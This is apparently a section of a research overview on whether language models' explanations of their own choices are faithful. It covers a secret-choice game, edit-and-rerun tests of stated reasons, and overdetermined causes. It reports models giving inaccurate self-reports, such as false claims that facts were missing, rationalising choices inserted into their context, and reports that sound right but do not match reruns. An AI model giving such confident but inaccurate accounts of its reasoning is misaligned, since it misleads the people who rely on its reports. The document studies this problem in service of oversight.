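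In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, researchers asked ten models to calculate how much could flow through a network, which was presented as text, as a picture, or as both. When the models had both, 88.3% of their reports implied that either version alone would have led to the same answer. When the researchers supplied one version at a time, both led to the original answer in only 54.6% of cases. The reports sounded right because the two versions contain the same information, so someone who knew the task but had never seen these models could have made the same mistake.

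If a model gives the same explanation in response to differently worded requests, the explanation is stable under those wordings. The experimenter still needs evidence from outside the explanations to show that it is accurate.

Shkolnikov points out that any later question puts the model in a new state before it replies. No request, not even a plain "Why?", is therefore neutral enough to serve as a baseline, so experimenters can only compare requests with one another.

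Relying on unprompted explanations doesn't solve the problem, because models often don't give them and they may be no more reliable than requested ones. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports a pilot in which three models answered 40 questions, each with several candidate answers. The models gave a reason for rejecting a particular candidate in 20.8% of cases without being asked and in 72.5% when asked directly, while their accuracy hardly changed. In both conditions, about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the candidate's profile contained the fact the model said was missing.

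*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* confirms that asking for a self-report along with the question can also affect the answer. The request lowered the open-weight models' performance by a median of 3.6 points across tasks, and by 18.4 points on the network problems with both versions present.

### The secret-choice experiment

Shkolnikov's secret-choice game is a case where it can be proved that no reason existed until the model was asked. He ran it in 2026 with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave each model ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." He then wrote the reply "DONE" into the transcript himself and asked which option the model had chosen. He read the probability of each possible reply directly from the model.

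| What the context contained before the question | What the model reported |
|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly, and "DONE" | Replies spread over all ten options |
| A statement that the secret choice was option 8 | Option 8, with about 99.9% of the probability |
| An option drawn at random from the model's own probabilities and added to the conversation | That option, in about 99% of branches |

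When a choice was written into the context, both models also correctly reported the value listed beside it in all 160 cases. So an inability to keep a secret choice or understand the question doesn't explain why they failed to name one consistent option in the first condition.

Regardless of these percentages, the runs can't have contained different choices, because every run was in the same state after "DONE".

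The same option could in principle have been present in every run without the models being able to report it, but then most of the reports would be false. The proof also doesn't cover a model that writes hidden reasoning before "DONE", because it might write "I'll take option 7" in one run and "option 3" in another, making the two contexts different.

Even a consistent report wouldn't prove that a secret choice existed. Shkolnikov's game also included five yes-or-no questions, whose scripted answers eventually left only option 8. A model that named option 8 at that point could have worked it out from the answers.

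Luo and colleagues interpreted changing replies in a similar game as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice had been written down, but almost none when one had been. The model can make a new choice with each question, so its replies can change without a change in belief.

Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. Once an option had been drawn and added to the conversation, the models defended it, much as models sometimes defend a swapped answer. When the context stated both a choice and a reason for it, that the option was even-numbered, the models gave that reason. This shows that they can repeat a reason written in their context, but not that they can report one that was never written down. The scoring also relied on the option's number, which the models had to put at the start of the sentence, so the scores show which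 option they defended but much less about the reasons they gave.

Ordinary answers do have causes. In the game, the instructions dictated "DONE", so the model didn't need to make a secret choice to produce it. But when a model picks a slogan, the pick appears in the text, and in every run its probability depends on the slogans, their order and the rest of the input.

If a model picks the fourth slogan in 80% of runs and the second in 20%, there can be a good explanation for why it favours the fourth. But if it answers directly from the same text each time, nothing in its state explains why one run produced the fourth and another the second. When asked why it picked the fourth slogan this time, the model may instead explain why it usually picks the fourth.

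### Editing the input and rerunning the decision

To decide between brevity and position, the experimenter can change the input according to each reason and see whether the model still picks the fourth slogan:

1. For each reported reason, write an edit that removes it and changes as little else as possible. For brevity, lengthen the slogan without changing its meaning. For position, move it to second place.
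2. Write a control edit that changes the input about as much but removes neither reason.
3. Run the original and every edited version many times in fresh contexts. Leave out the request for an explanation, unless the model had read it before its original answer.
4. Compare how often the model picks the same slogan.

Here are invented results from 200 runs of each version:

| Version of the input | Runs in which the model picks the slogan |
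|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Control edit | 79% |
| Brevity removed | 78% |
| Position removed | 35% |

Removing position lowers the rate by 45 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so position clearly mattered. Removing brevity lowers it by 2 points, with a margin of about 8, so brevity may have had no effect or an effect of up to about 10 points. Running each version 1,000 times would reduce the margin for brevity to under 4 points.

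The explanations that named position were therefore closer to the truth, and the wording "over the other three" produced more of them. But that wording might lead the model to name position every time, even when position has no effect. To find out whether it is the better request, the experimenter has to repeat the procedure with other lists, including some where moving the slogan changes nothing.

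The rerun needs a fresh context because the old conversation can reveal the expected result. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had models solve maths problems, rewrite each problem so that their answer would become a target number, and then solve the rewritten version. The table shows how often the models gave the target number.

| Model | Fresh context | Earlier conversation still present |
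|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 6% | 85% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 13% | 61% |

The earlier conversation contained the target number, so the models may have repeated it. On some other tasks, including the conversation lowered success rates. For yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, the Llama model's success rate fell from 90% in a fresh context to 77% with the conversation present. An experimenter therefore can't correct for the earlier conversation by subtracting a fixed amount.

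Keeping the conversation may still help when the model writes an edit meant to reverse its prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* compared three ways of asking for such an edit. Having the model predict and write the edit in one conversation gave the highest success rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task, compared with about 7 expected by chance.

However, an edit that changes the answer may alter far more than the reported reason. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between changing the answer and keeping the edit small. By default, models tended to write edits that changed the answer but revealed little about the reason for it. For example, replacing the fourth slogan with nonsense would stop the model from picking it, but wouldn't show that brevity mattered. When testing conflicting explanations, it is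 safer for the experimenter to write the edits.

### Supplying the fact that a candidate lacked

When a model's reason is that something was missing, the experimenter has to add the missing thing to test that reason. Rastogi tested such reasons with questions that came with several candidate answers and a short profile of each. The models picked a candidate, then named one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked.

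Asked which film's director had died later, a Llama model rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence about a director's death in 2010 from another candidate's profile, changed the film's name, and added it to the rejected profile. When asked again in a fresh context, the model picked *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. The added sentence was false, but the model's original objection was only that the information was missing.

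A switch could also happen because any added sentence draws attention to a candidate. Rastogi therefore tested three other edits. One added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the rejected profile. The other two added either the relevant sentence or the irrelevant one to a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. He also repeated all 1,264 questions unedited, and no answer changed.

Each comparison in the table counts only the questions where exactly one of the two edits made the model pick the edited candidate. The p-values are corrected for twelve comparisons.

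| Comparison | First edit only | Second edit only | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate, four options | 25 | 7 | 0.021 |
| The same with three other models | 10 | 6 | 1.0 |
| The same with the original models and six options | 32 | 15 | 0.149 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate, four options | 17 | 6 | 0.243 |
| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected or the unmentioned candidate, six options | 36 | 9 | 0.0008 |

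The first comparison is evidence that the missing fact mattered, but the effect was small. Across about 380 questions, the missing fact led to a switch only about 5 percentage points more often than the irrelevant sentence did, even though the odds ratio was 3.57 (25 divided by 7). The result didn't clearly repeat with other models or more options, though the run with other models was smaller and may have missed a similar effect.

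In the clearest result, an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when added to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. The rejected candidate was often the model's second choice, so a small change may have been enough to make the model switch to that candidate. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, an experimenter could have mistaken this difference for evidence that the model had reported its real reason.

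The edits also made the text less natural. The added sentences came from profiles of other things, and those giving the missing fact differed from the irrelevant ones in how unnatural they were for the models. In the one-third of questions where the two were most similar in this way, the odds ratio for the first comparison fell to 2.0, which could easily be due to chance.

Even a clean result would not establish what caused the model's first decision. The model makes its second decision from a different text, and a new date may be relevant whether or not its absence caused the first rejection. In a question about who died later, an added date can even change which candidate appears to be correct. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

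The bakery test has the same gap, but it matters less there because moving a slogan adds no new information about the slogan, and the experimenter compares rates over many runs. The experimenter still has to infer what influenced the original pick from how the model responds to two versions of the input.

When the model doesn't change its answer, the stated reason may still be correct. A film's profile might lack both the director's name and date of death, and the model could reject it for missing either one. Supplying the date alone would then not change the answer, even though its absence was a real reason for the rejection.

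### When either cause is enough

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike. Both works discuss components inside a neural network, but the logic also applies to features of the input.

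In another invented bakery test, the experimenter removes brevity and position separately and together. The table shows how often the model picks the slogan.

| | Last in the list | Second in the list |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 80% | 77% |
| **Lengthened** | 78% | 25% |

Removing one feature lowers the rate by only 2 or 3 points, depending on the feature, but removing both lowers it by 55 points. Either feature is enough to keep the rate near 80%, so the explanations that cited brevity and those that cited position each named a real cause. An experimenter who looked only at the single edits might wrongly conclude that both explanations were made up.

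Mueller recommends adding a possible cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. In the table, this means starting with the long slogan in second place. Shortening it raises the rate from 25% to 77%, and moving it to the end instead raises the rate to 78%, so shortness and final position each have a large effect when the other is missing.

Sometimes one cause takes over only when another is gone. Mueller describes this as preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken a moment later. In the earlier example, removing brevity made almost no difference, and removing position lowered the rate to 35%. If removing both lowered it to 10%, then removing brevity would lower the rate by 25 points once position was gone. An experimenter who tested brevity only in the original list would miss this effect. Even with all these rates, the experimenter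 couldn't tell whether brevity played no part in the original picks or played a part that position made unnecessary.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten reported reasons give 1,024 versions of the input. A smaller test is to remove all ten, then restore each one on its own. With the original and the ten single removals, this takes 22 versions. It finds any reason that is enough by itself to produce the answer, but it can miss reasons that work only in combination.

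It is unclear how often single edits fail in this way. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. Effects usually add up, so each component still makes a measurable difference. But whole inputs are often redundant. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* included 55 questions about driving scenes, with six camera views split into two sets of three. In 59.3% of cases, each set alone led to the same answer as both together, so removing one set couldn't show which the model had relied on.

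The researchers also knew which camera view contained the evidence for each answer. When the models' reports pointed to a single set, it was the one with that view in 97.3% of cases, compared with 86.9% when the reruns pointed to a single set. The higher percentage doesn't make the reports a better guide to what influenced the model, because a model can recognise which view contains the evidence after reaching its answer in some other way, just as a person looking at the pictures could.
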